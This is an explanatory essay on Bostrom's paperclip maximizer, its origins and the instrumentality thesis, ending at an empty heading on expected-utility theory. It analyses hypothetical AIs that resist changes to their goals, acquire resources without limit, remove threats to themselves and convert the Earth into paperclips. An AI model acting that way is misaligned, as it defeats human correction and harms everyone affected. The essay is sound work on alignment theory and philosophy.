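# Bostrom's Paperclip Maximizer and the Instrumentality Thesis in Expected-Utility Models of AI

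## What is the paperclip maximizer, and what did Bostrom use it to show?

The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a short conference paper in 2003, and it has since become the best-known example in the debate over whether a very capable machine could do enormous harm without malice on anyone's part. In the usual telling, the machine is far more intelligent than any human and uses that intelligence to acquire metal, energy and factories until it has turned the Earth and a good part of space over to paperclip production. Humans die out because they need the Earth to live.

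In this literature, an agent is anything that selects its actions for the sake of some result. People are agents, and a computer program may be one. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. It is also called a "terminal goal" or "top goal", and Bostrom in 2003 also used "supergoal". An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, the paperclip maximizer wants steel only for making paperclips, and would stop wanting it if it found a better way to make them without steel.

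Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that does far better than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community accomplish things that no single person could, but they do not qualify either because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Bostrom points out, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

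The word "wisdom" in that definition causes some trouble, since many people would say that a wise being would not turn a galaxy into paperclips. Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) avoids this problem by using "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent that is intelligent in this sense is good at working out what will happen and how to get what it wants, whether or not what it wants is worth having. Readers who prefer a richer meaning of "intelligence" can substitute "competence" without changing the argument.

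### The two passages of 2003

Paperclips appear twice in the 2003 paper, and Bostrom makes a different claim each time.

Early on, Bostrom lists eight ways superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. These include that it might be the last invention humans ever need to make, and that extra copies of it would cost almost nothing. The paperclip example appears under the seventh, that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom says a superintelligence could have the highest goal of serving humanity, or even one particular person, and feel no wish to rebel. It could just as well have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it.

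Bostrom uses both the willing servant and the paperclip maximizer to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, though most retellings keep only the paperclips. People who expect any clever machine to resent its masters are reasoning from what humans are like, and so are people who expect it to arrive at noble ideals. At this point in the paper, Bostrom has not yet described anyone making a mistake or any harm to the planet. He claims only that such a mind could exist, and he hardly argues for it, writing just that it "seems perfectly possible."

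Bostrom returns to paperclips in the last section, which discusses whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. By then he has added the premise that the first superintelligence would plausibly be very powerful, quite possibly without any rival, and able to defeat attempts to stop it from carrying out its top goal. The choice of goal therefore matters a great deal, and he recommends a philanthropic one. He then considers how the attempt to give it such a goal might fail. The creators might build the machine to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and end up with a superintelligence that converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. A subtler failure is a "false utopia" that looks desirable to people now but has permanently lost something essential to human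 flourishing.

The first passage is about which minds are possible and the second is about what might go wrong, and different evidence bears on each. If a philosopher showed that great intelligence always brings decent values, that would refute both the claim about possible minds and the accident scenario. If an engineer found a reliable way to give a machine exactly the goal its makers intend, most of the worry about accidents would disappear, but the claim about possible minds would be unaffected. The accident also depends on the premise about power, because people could switch off a paperclip maximizer that they could easily overpower. Showing that the machine is possible doesn't show how probable it is, and the 2003 paper gives no estimate.

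Later accounts tend to omit two further details of the paper. First, Bostrom does not say what mistake the programmers made. They might have written down a foolish goal, or they might have written down a good one and got something else. His closing warning to be careful what one wishes for from a superintelligence suggests a foolish goal, but does not settle the question. Second, he ended by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", rather than using the example to argue for a halt. He thought that superintelligence would probably arrive sooner or later anyway, and that it could help against other dangers such as the military use of advanced nanotechnology.

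### Sand, pi and a factory

*The Superintelligent Will* drops the story of the accident. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), to calculate the digits of pi forever, or to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time it could still affect. Paperclips are now one of three interchangeable examples. He uses them to illustrate what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

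This time Bostrom compares an artificial mind with a space alien. Even a very strange alien would be a product of evolution, so one could reasonably guess that it cares about food, injury, predators or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. Bostrom then goes beyond the 2003 paper, and beyond the question of what is possible, by claiming that an AI with a simple goal of this kind would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He gives little support for this claim at that point. It is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, since a rule for counting objects is shorter than a description of a good life, but much less obvious for a system that picks up its goals in training. In a footnote to the same paper, he separates the two questions, noting that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build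 in practice.

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom also argues that an agent that wants only digits of pi, or only paperclips, would in many situations have reason to gather resources without limit and to remove threats to itself. He adds that this might hold even for an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips.

The best-known version comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that manages production in a factory is given the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The book treats this as a "malignant" failure, one that only a very capable system could produce. A summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies lists the three kinds that Bostrom distinguishes: perverse instantiation, in which the machine achieves a harmless-looking goal in a way its makers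 would hate; infrastructure profusion, in which it converts everything within reach into equipment for some goal; and mind crime, the mistreatment of minds inside the machine's own computations. The paperclip factory is an example of infrastructure profusion, and Bostrom also considers a factory whose target is only a million paperclips.

In Bostrom's 2003 version of the example, a team makes an unspecified mistake, and the result is a machine that makes paperclips. In his 2014 book, someone who runs a paperclip factory asks the machine for paperclips, and it carries out the request to an extreme. This easily missed change makes the story better but narrower, because it suggests that the whole danger lies in careless instructions.

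The machine's exact goal has also varied. Bostrom's 2003 version maximizes the manufacture of paperclips, and his 2012 version maximizes their number. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the most exact version in *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry for AI researchers. His agent values outcomes in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Either manufacture or Yudkowsky's measure would serve Bostrom's purposes, but they would lead to different behaviour. An agent that cared only about manufacture could melt down its paperclips and remake them forever, whereas Yudkowsky's would make them early and guard them.

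### Where the example came from

The idea that a machine might wreck the world in pursuit of a harmless task is older than the paperclip maximizer. In one version, a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. This version is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, but the attribution is uncertain. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry in the same researchers' encyclopedia, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky in slightly different words. Muehlhauser (2012), in a history of ideas about AI risk, lists a 1984 work by Minsky among early treatments of machines whose rules have unintended consequences.

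The Riemann case was in circulation before Bostrom's paper. The Alignment Forum entry gives a page reference for it in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length document from 2001. Bostrom cites that document in 2003, but not for the paperclips, for which he credits nobody. The Riemann case is related to the paperclip example but is not an earlier version of it. Mathematicians badly want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the harm comes entirely from the means. With paperclips the end is worthless too, at least in such quantities, which makes the example suitable for a claim about which goals a mind can have.

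Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the mailing lists of the transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond present human limits. In an early exchange there, they disagreed about the point that the paperclips would later illustrate. Bostrom doubted that superintelligence implies morality, because a machine might recognize what is good and still lack the motive to act on it. Yudkowsky, who later changed his mind, thought that if something really was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind superintelligent beings. He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of values.

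It is disputed whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom came up with the paperclip example, and the documents don't settle it. The earliest known dated mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, where he described a hostile AI consisting only of computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August that year. Authors submit conference papers well in advance, so he could have written the passage before or after the message. Yudkowsky was later asked on the writer Sam Harris's podcast whether the example began with Bostrom. He answered "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it could still be Bostrom. The transcript is *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute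 (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

The community around Yudkowsky has changed its account of who first described the paperclip maximizer. An older version of the *Paperclip maximizer* wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, credits Bostrom's paper. According to the entry's edit history, editors later credited conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. Based on the dated evidence, Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention and Bostrom wrote the earliest known paper that describes it. It remains unknown who thought of it first, or whether one of them got it from the other in conversation.

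### Squiggles

Yudkowsky objects more to how people interpret the paperclip example than to who gets credit for it. He told Harris that he had been answering someone who felt that humans shouldn't constrain minds smarter than their own, because such minds would surely create something worthwhile. He replied that a superintelligence might end up with an essentially random goal, and that a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip might happen to satisfy it best. His example involved no factory. He said that nobody at a serious laboratory is foolish enough to tell an AI to make paperclips, and that scenarios in which somebody does are film plots. He worried that it is technically hard to give an AI a particular goal at all, and to make it keep that goal. In MIRI's transcript, "paperclips" stands for whatever an AI ends up making instead of what was intended, provided that it is worthless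 even to someone with very broad sympathies.

LessWrong's editors have since renamed the site's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, and it describes paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. A historical note in the entry uses two terms from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An outer alignment failure occurs when the people in charge specify the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure occurs when the system's internal processes settle on a different goal from the one specified. According to the note, many readers took the paperclips as an example of outer alignment failure, but Yudkowsky meant them as an example of inner alignment failure.

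The distinction matters in practice because better instructions would fix a badly chosen goal, but even a perfect instruction gives no protection if training does not reliably produce the goal it describes. The historical evidence for the squiggle reading, though, is mostly what Yudkowsky said years later. His message of March 2003 mentions neither molecular shapes nor a failed attempt to give the AI some other goal. LessWrong's editors seem to have noticed this problem. Their note at first stated what the "originally intended lesson" was, and a later edit changed this to a report of what Yudkowsky "has since stated". The squiggle maximizer is probably best treated as a second thought experiment that uses the same object. It does not correct Bostrom's, because his 2003 wording allows either kind of failure and his claim about possible minds does not depend on how the AI got its goal.

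### What the example does not claim

Nobody in this literature predicts an actual paperclip maximizer. According to the older LessWrong entry, paperclips are an appealing example partly because people are very unlikely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, the goal stirs no strong feelings. The entry also gives examples with goals that people care about much more. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporizing all humans, and one that aimed to maximize smiles could cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The objection that no company would ever ask for infinite paperclips is therefore correct but does not refute Bostrom's argument, though it is a reason not to use the factory story as a forecast.

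The paperclip maximizer harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goal, not out of malice. In a much-quoted line, Yudkowsky says that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it has other uses for the atoms in a human body. The machine's lack of hostility is little comfort, because it doesn't make the harm any smaller. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the paperclip maximizer to argue that an AI might pursue its goals so differently from people that comparing it to any human type, even a psychopath, would not be helpful.

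The paperclip maximizer has a single goal to keep the example simple. Yudkowsky has pointed out that an agent that wanted paperclips and staples would be about as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips. Bostrom did not suppose that every mind has one overriding aim. In 2003 he wrote that humans have so many competing drives and ideals that there may be no fact about what their top goal is. A superintelligence might or might not resemble them. He hoped it would have one clearly identified top goal, as the paperclip maximizer does, because a machine built that way would have reason to keep its goal, so one with a friendly goal instead could be relied on to stay friendly.

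## What does the instrumentality thesis say, and is it true of rationality?

The instrumentality thesis is the claim that reason, or intelligence, serves to choose means and does not determine final goals. Someone who wants to cross a river can reason well or badly about whether to swim or look for a bridge. But according to the thesis, reasoning alone cannot make anyone want to be on the other side, unless being there serves something else they already want. Philosophers usually call this view "instrumentalism about practical reason", where practical reason means reasoning about what to do. Many also call it "Humean", after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

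If the instrumentality thesis is true, the paperclip maximizer's reasoning is not faulty merely because it wants paperclips. Whether the thesis is true depends on what "reason" means, and the writers usually cited for it do not all use the word in the same sense.

### Hume, Russell and Simon

Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). By "passions" he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including calm ones such as benevolence and love of life. He thought people mistake the calm passions for reason because these passions disturb the mind so little.

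Hume's first argument starts from what reason does. It traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and it discovers causes and effects, but neither activity moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and nobody cares what causes what if they are indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Hume concluded that since reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot oppose one either. His second argument is that a belief represents the world and may get it wrong, whereas a passion represents nothing and therefore cannot contradict the truth. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume accepted the consequence that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched need not be unreasonable.

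Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, he said, the judgment is at fault, not the passion.

Hume's view goes further than the instrumentality thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the only way out is through the window. He wants to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He believes nothing false, so Hume would have to say that he does nothing contrary to reason. Several scholars conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though others dispute that reading. Hubin (1999), who defends the modern view in *What's Special About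 Humeanism*, says that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality and that today's "Humean" theories descend from his ideas. Hume supports the claim that reason does not set ends, but he is a doubtful source for the claim that reason requires people to take the means to their ends.

In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), the logician Bertrand Russell (no relation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell) quoted Hume's sentence about reason being the slave of the passions and fully agreed with it. Russell took "reason" to mean choosing "the right means" to whatever one wants to achieve. For a traveller who wants to go to New York, that means not boarding the plane for Constantinople. He added that there is "no such thing as an irrational aim", except in the sense of an aim that is impossible to achieve. This exception might apply to a machine that aimed to make an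 infinite number of paperclips, but not to one that aimed to make as many as possible.

Russell moves from the meaning of the word "reason" to a claim about what anyone may reasonably want. That is a bigger step than he makes it look, because his opponents can reply that they use "reason" more broadly. He also changed his mind about ethics many times, and his book represents only one stage of his thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* discusses the book under the heading "Russell's Humean Wobble".

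Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1983 that reason is "wholly instrumental". Boris Smus quotes the passage in a review of Simon's book. In it, Simon adds that reason cannot tell people where to go and "at best it can tell us how to get there". Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes another passage, in which Simon says that reason starts "only after it has been supplied with a suitable set of inputs". These must include some values to achieve, which Simon calls "should's", and some facts about the world, or "is's". Simon's version could almost serve as the specification of a computer program, which makes it the closest of the three to AI. It also brings out a difference between people, who in Hume's account have passions by nature, and machines, which get their "should's" from their designers or from whatever process the designers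 set going.

### A definition, a norm and a design assumption

In discussions of AI, "instrumentalism" refers to at least three different claims, and people who accept one often assume they have accepted the others.

The weakest version of the thesis is a definition, so it can be unhelpful or misleading but not false. *The Superintelligent Will* uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom deliberately writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers build more into "rationality" than he needs. Derek Parfit, for instance, thought it irrational to be indifferent to any pain that will come on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on this, since a person with that indifference might still plan superbly. He wants to predict what various systems would do, and for that purpose their skill at finding means is the most relevant thing to know.

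The second claim is a norm, and it can be false. Fehige (2001) writes in *Instrumentalism* that the choice of means "can be more or less rational, but our ends themselves can't". An instrumentalist in this sense can still call a final goal cruel, boring or dangerous, and can fight anyone who has it, but can't call the goal irrational. Fehige warns that the force of the claim depends on what counts as an end. On his own account, people's ends are roughly the things that would please them if they thought about them fully and vividly. A paperclip maximizer that felt nothing would have no ends in that sense.

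Someone can accept Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means and still hold that some final goals are contrary to reason. A Kantian who thinks that fraud is contrary to reason, for example, can agree that some swindlers are very intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Even if the definition implies that no final goal is unintelligent, it does not follow that no final goal is contrary to reason, because Bostrom defined only "intelligence" in this narrow way and nobody has agreed to define "reason" similarly.

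The third claim, a design assumption, is that AI developers should build machines to pursue ends supplied from outside. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, calls this the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes for it. He rejects it because people find it very hard to state an objective precisely enough to avoid unintended harm, a difficulty he calls the King Midas problem. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, describe the standard model as "an extreme form of instrumentalism".

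An engineer can follow the standard model while rejecting the norm. Someone who believes that many goals are irrational has particular reason to worry about a machine that will pursue any goal. Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it. Wright and Sparks welcome this as a retreat from purely instrumental notions of rational agency. The retreat is limited because the machine would work out which particular ends to pursue, but its designers would still supply the overall aim of satisfying human preferences.

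### Two theses with similar names

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, while the norm is about whether an agent's final goals can be irrational. Someone might think that wanting only paperclips is thoroughly irrational but that such an agent could exist, just as irrational people do. Someone else might think that no goal is irrational but that some goals could never occur in a highly intelligent mind. Bostrom notes that Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs alone never move anyone to act, can support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not presuppose it.

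The instrumental convergence thesis, whose name is even more confusing, states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because attaining them would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This claim about shared means depends on facts about the world, such as how useful energy is, and not on whether reason can judge ends.

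In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin distinguishes two claims. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that people have an instrumental reason to do something only if it promotes one of their goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has such a reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. The second, which is much more controversial, is that all reasons for action are instrumental. Sharadin also points out that philosophers who are not instrumentalists have used convergence arguments. On a common reading, Kant argued that people have reason to help one another because anyone with limited powers will sometimes need help, whatever their goals are. John Rawls argued that everyone has reason to want certain basic goods, whatever they think a good life is.

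### The case for the norm

Hume's most accessible argument is in a later work, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If you ask a man why he exercises, Hume wrote, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure either. The chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want something for its own sake.

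The paperclip maximizer wants steel because it wants paperclips, and it can give no further reason for wanting paperclips. Hume's man can't give a reason for hating pain either, so the lack of a reason doesn't show that the machine has reasoned badly.

This argument correctly shows that justification has to stop somewhere. Even philosophers who think that some things are good whatever anyone wants will agree, but they will add that some stopping places are better than others. Hume's chains end in pain and pleasure, where most people would be content to stop, and his argument would look less persuasive if they ended in paperclips. To reach the norm, an instrumentalist also needs the premise that only the agent's own feelings and desires determine where a chain may stop. Hume gets that premise from his claim that passions represent nothing and so cannot be mistaken. Someone who thinks that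 wanting a thing involves seeing it as worth having, and that one can be wrong about this, will not accept that claim.

Hubin argues from motivation instead. Reasons for action should typically move people to act, and if people's reasons come from their desires, it is easy to see why they do. Korsgaard had already replied that every theory can offer a similar explanation. Whatever a theory counts as a reason, its supporters can say that people will respond to it so far as they are rational.

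Hubin divides the Humean view into two parts. The first, which he calls "pure instrumentalism", is that anyone who has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The second is that all reasons ultimately come from the agent's desires, broadly understood to include caring and valuing. He argues that the first part, taken on its own, is close to undeniable. An apparent counterexample is a thirsty hiker to whom the Devil offers a cold ale in exchange for the soul of the hiker's child, since it seems absurd to say that the hiker has any reason to accept. Hubin replies that the hiker may have a reason to accept, but one that is far outweighed by his reasons to refuse. Alternatively, the hiker has reason to want a drink of ale but not a drink at that price, in which case he has no reason to accept. If opponents must accept the first part anyway, then Humeans can claim a connection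 between reasons and motivation that their rivals lack. Hubin says that this falls well short of a full defence, but he thinks Humeanism is the theory to beat, partly because some form of it seems to underlie most theories of rationality in the social and behavioural sciences.

James Dreier's argument draws on a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles keeps adding the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts each addition and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Similarly, someone might accept goals but never draw any conclusion about means. Giving this person the additional goal of being rational would be useless, because they would not take the means to that goal either. Dreier infers that nobody can respond to reasons at all without means-end reasoning, and that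 the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The first inference is plausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the second on the grounds that needing an ability in order to respond to reasons implies nothing about what those reasons are.

### Korsgaard's objection

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argues that instrumentalists are not entitled even to the one principle they accept, that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she concludes that this principle "cannot stand alone".

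Suppose that a man intends to poison his neighbour and needs to buy poison. Under the means-end principle, a reason to pursue an end gives him a reason to take the means, but the principle gives him no reason to pursue the end itself. If he has no reason to kill his neighbour, the principle therefore gives him no reason to buy the poison. The same is true of every other end, including harmless ones. Anyone who holds that the principle is the whole of practical reason must then conclude that nobody has a reason to do anything. Avoiding this conclusion requires accepting another principle, one that gives people reasons to adopt ends.

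Korsgaard does not think a mere desire can provide what is missing. A person who wants a BMW but refuses the kind of job that would pay for one need not be irrational. The requirement applies only to people who *will* an end, meaning they commit themselves to bringing it about. According to Korsgaard, people cannot do that without taking the end to be good in some sense and thinking there is a reason to pursue it.

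In *Against All Reason*, Finlay describes a related Kantian charge. The means-end principle applies to people whatever they want, so its authority cannot come from any particular desire. An instrumentalist who accepts it has therefore accepted one command of pure reason, and has no principled ground for dismissing the idea that there are others, such as a command to act morally.

Most instrumentalists can answer the first part of this by saying that they never relied on the means-end principle alone. They also hold the second part of Hubin's Humeanism, that people have reason to pursue what they most deeply want. This supplies the reasons for ends that the means-end principle then transfers to means. But this second claim is itself a principle about ends, although a very undemanding one, and its defenders need to explain why wanting something gives anyone a reason to pursue it.

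Another answer is to drop the talk of reasons and say that instrumental irrationality is a kind of incoherence. Kant compared a doctor with a poisoner. If each intends a result, believes that a certain step is necessary, and refuses to take it, they are incoherent in the same way, although only the doctor has a good end. Each could become coherent by either taking the step or giving up the end. This requirement doesn't depend on anyone having a reason for the end. But it is hard to say why anyone ought to be coherent. Some philosophers deny that people always ought to be, and treat incoherence as a sign that a mind is working badly, much as blurred vision is a sign that an eye is working badly.

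Korsgaard's claim about willing is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that people sometimes pursue an end they see nothing good in, and that they can do so efficiently or inefficiently. Korsgaard also argues that someone who was always deflected from their ends by idleness or depression would not really be an agent. Even if that is right, it gives people a reason to avoid constant failure, but not each particular failure.

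Finlay accepts the Kantian charge that a means-end principle issued by reason would bring other commands of reason with it, but he concludes that there is no such principle. He says the apparent requirement is a product of confusion, and Humeans can explain in other ways why people seem irrational when they neglect the means to their ends. The journal article *Practical Nihilism* similarly argues that Korsgaard shows at most that instrumentalism is unstable, so that one must either accept principles about ends or deny that there are any practical requirements at all. She assumes that nobody can seriously take the second option, so her argument is incomplete if somebody can.

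Korsgaard's objection seems to succeed against anyone who says that the means-end principle is the only source of reasons. It is much weaker against instrumentalists who say that desires are the source, and it has almost no force against a thorough sceptic, as many recent interpreters take Hume to be. It also has little bearing on what a machine could do. If Korsgaard is right, a paperclip maximizer that saw nothing good in paperclips would not be willing an end in the full sense and so would not be required to buy steel, but it might still buy it.

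### Ebenezer and the Aristotelian view

The opposing, "substantive" view of rationality is that some final goals are themselves contrary to reason. Adrian Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* gives the example of someone whose final end is to spend the evenings howling at the moon. Piper calls this patently irrational and complains that the standard model of rationality, on which rational people maximize utility, cannot explain why. It counts efficient howling as rational. An instrumentalist can reply that the example seems irrational because nearly everyone also wants sleep, friends and the respect of their neighbours. It is much harder to say what is irrational about howling for a creature that wants nothing else.

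Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, offer both an example and a theory drawn from Aristotle. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends, which seems at first to support the instrumentality thesis. They argue that this reading, which they attribute to Stuart Russell among others, misunderstands what he meant by means. For Aristotle, deliberating involves seeing which actions would *constitute* an end, not just which would cause it. He compared it with geometry, where someone who wants to draw a square inside a circle looks only for steps that count as a geometrical construction. If the figure can't be constructed, there are no such steps. Similarly, a doctor's end is really good health, and an orator's is good persuasion, which nobody can achieve by deceiving the audience. On this view, nobody can deliberate well about how to attain a bad end.

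Sparks and Wright ask how an AI assistant should treat a hypothetical man, Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money. He works tirelessly and neglects his relationships and other interests, all of which is consistent with his preferences. An assistant based on the economic model of rationality would check carefully whether he was confused about what he wanted. If he was not, it would have to help him get more money. An assistant based on the Aristotelian model would regard his goal as mistaken because it is destroying his wellbeing. It would take his true objective to be wealth, meaning the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the other parts of a good life.

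Instrumentalists can reply to the geometrical comparison by agreeing that some means constitute an end instead of causing it. Hubin counts part-whole relations as means-end relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata as part of playing the whole. But bad ends have parts too, so the constitutive relation does not by itself exclude them. Humiliating someone in public, for example, consists of particular words and gestures, which a cruel person can choose with great skill. Aristotle excludes bad ends by further assuming that an end worth deliberating about must be good, which is the point in dispute. He also had a separate word, usually translated as "cleverness", for the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Ebenezer certainly has this ability, which is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

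Instrumentalists can also accept much of the verdict on Ebenezer. Most real misers want affection and respect as well as money, and an instrumentalist can tell such a man that his obsession is keeping him from things he wants more. The two sides disagree only about a completely consistent Ebenezer, who has no such desires even on reflection. An instrumentalist can still say that this Ebenezer is living badly, and may even agree that his life is bad for him whatever he thinks of it. The remaining question is whether he is also making a mistake in reasoning. Sparks and Wright have a theory on which he is, but their example alone does not settle it, because showing that he has ruined his life does not by itself show that he is irrational.

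Sparks and Wright argue only that AI researchers should take parts of Aristotle's model seriously, not that they have refuted the economic model, and they raise several doubts about Aristotle's model themselves. An assistant that corrected people's ends would be paternalistic, because reasonable people in a modern society disagree about what a good life is and the assistant would impose one answer on all of them. It would also be harder to build, since it would have to learn what is good for people as well as what they choose. On the worry about control, they reply that only humans can have human virtues, so a machine trying to learn about those virtues could never ignore what people think and do. They admit that this does not fully answer the worry about paternalism, and that a thinner theory, on which an AI defers to people except when they would harm others, might serve as well.

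Their argument does not transfer easily to the paperclip maximizer. Ebenezer has the wrong end because money is crowding out things that a human being needs. The maximizer is not human and may have no wellbeing that its obsession could destroy.

### Is a machine with pointless goals intelligent?

In their other paper, Wright and Sparks apply the substantive view to machines. They say that a machine that does not do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is and however well it satisfies human preferences. On this view, the paperclip maximizer is not intelligent, so it cannot be a superintelligence with an odd goal.

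Wright and Sparks would predict the same behavior from the machine as Bostrom would, so their dispute with him is over the word "intelligent" rather than a fact. They do not deny that a machine could take "sophisticated and efficient means to pointless ends". They even urge designers to build machines that respond to reasons for adopting ends, which would be unnecessary if skill at finding means always brought that responsiveness with it. Bostrom can therefore give up the word "intelligent" and speak of competence instead. If he is right about what a competent machine would do, people would be in just as much danger from it.

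If finding means depended on seeing one's ends as good, there would be a dispute about facts. *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* (O'Connell, 2024) argues for something like this. The usual assumption is that whether one action is a means to another does not depend on what the agent thinks of the end. O'Connell argues that this assumption leaves unexplained how agents identify means, and that what counts as a means depends on their reasons for acting. Chess programs are an awkward case for such a general claim, since they find excellent moves without any view about whether winning is worthwhile. One might answer that the programmers did the relevant thinking when they decided what would count as winning. In any case, O'Connell requires only that agents regard their ends as good, not that the ends be good, so a machine that regarded making paperclips as good could satisfy the condition.

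The choice of word still has consequences. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. They argue that anyone who defines intelligence, even to measure it neutrally, makes choices about what is worth having and worth building. On this view, Wright and Sparks are disagreeing with other researchers about what the field should count as success when they write that building ever more capable machines of the standard kind "does not necessarily constitute progress in AI research".

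They also claim that developers cannot align machines with human values while conceiving of rational agency in strictly instrumental terms. This claim about engineering is substantive and could turn out to be false. It also faces a practical difficulty, because designers who wanted a machine to respond to good reasons would have to give it a way to tell good reasons from bad. Sparks and Wright notice the problem in a footnote to their paper on Aristotle. They suggest that a machine could learn from examples of wise people, but that its programmers would have to choose the examples and might choose badly, again specifying the wrong thing.

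## How does expected-utility theory build in the instrumentality thesis?

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists use it to model people, and AI researchers adopted it as an account of what a rational machine would do. The theory uses a utility function to assign each possible outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it, but it has no rule about which outcomes should get high numbers. In practice, it therefore treats reason as a way of getting whatever one wants. This doesn't prove the instrumentality thesis, and someone who rejects the thesis can still use the mathematics.

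### The formula

An agent that follows the theory chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The symbol Σₒ means that the products P(o | a) × U(o) are added up over all possible outcomes. If several actions tie for the highest total, the agent may choose any of them.

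The probabilities usually represent the agent's own degrees of belief. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the mathematics doesn't require this, and one could use objective chances instead. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret "if the agent does a". Some ask how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent does a, and others ask how likely a is to bring the outcome about. The two readings lead to different choices in a few puzzles, such as one where a reliable predictor has already acted on a guess about the agent's choice, but not in the examples below.

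Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to mean a measure of preference, so an outcome has more utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. A machine that feels nothing can have a utility function in this sense. Preferences also need not be selfish, so a parent who would rather die than let their child die can have one too.

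### One set of beliefs, three utility functions

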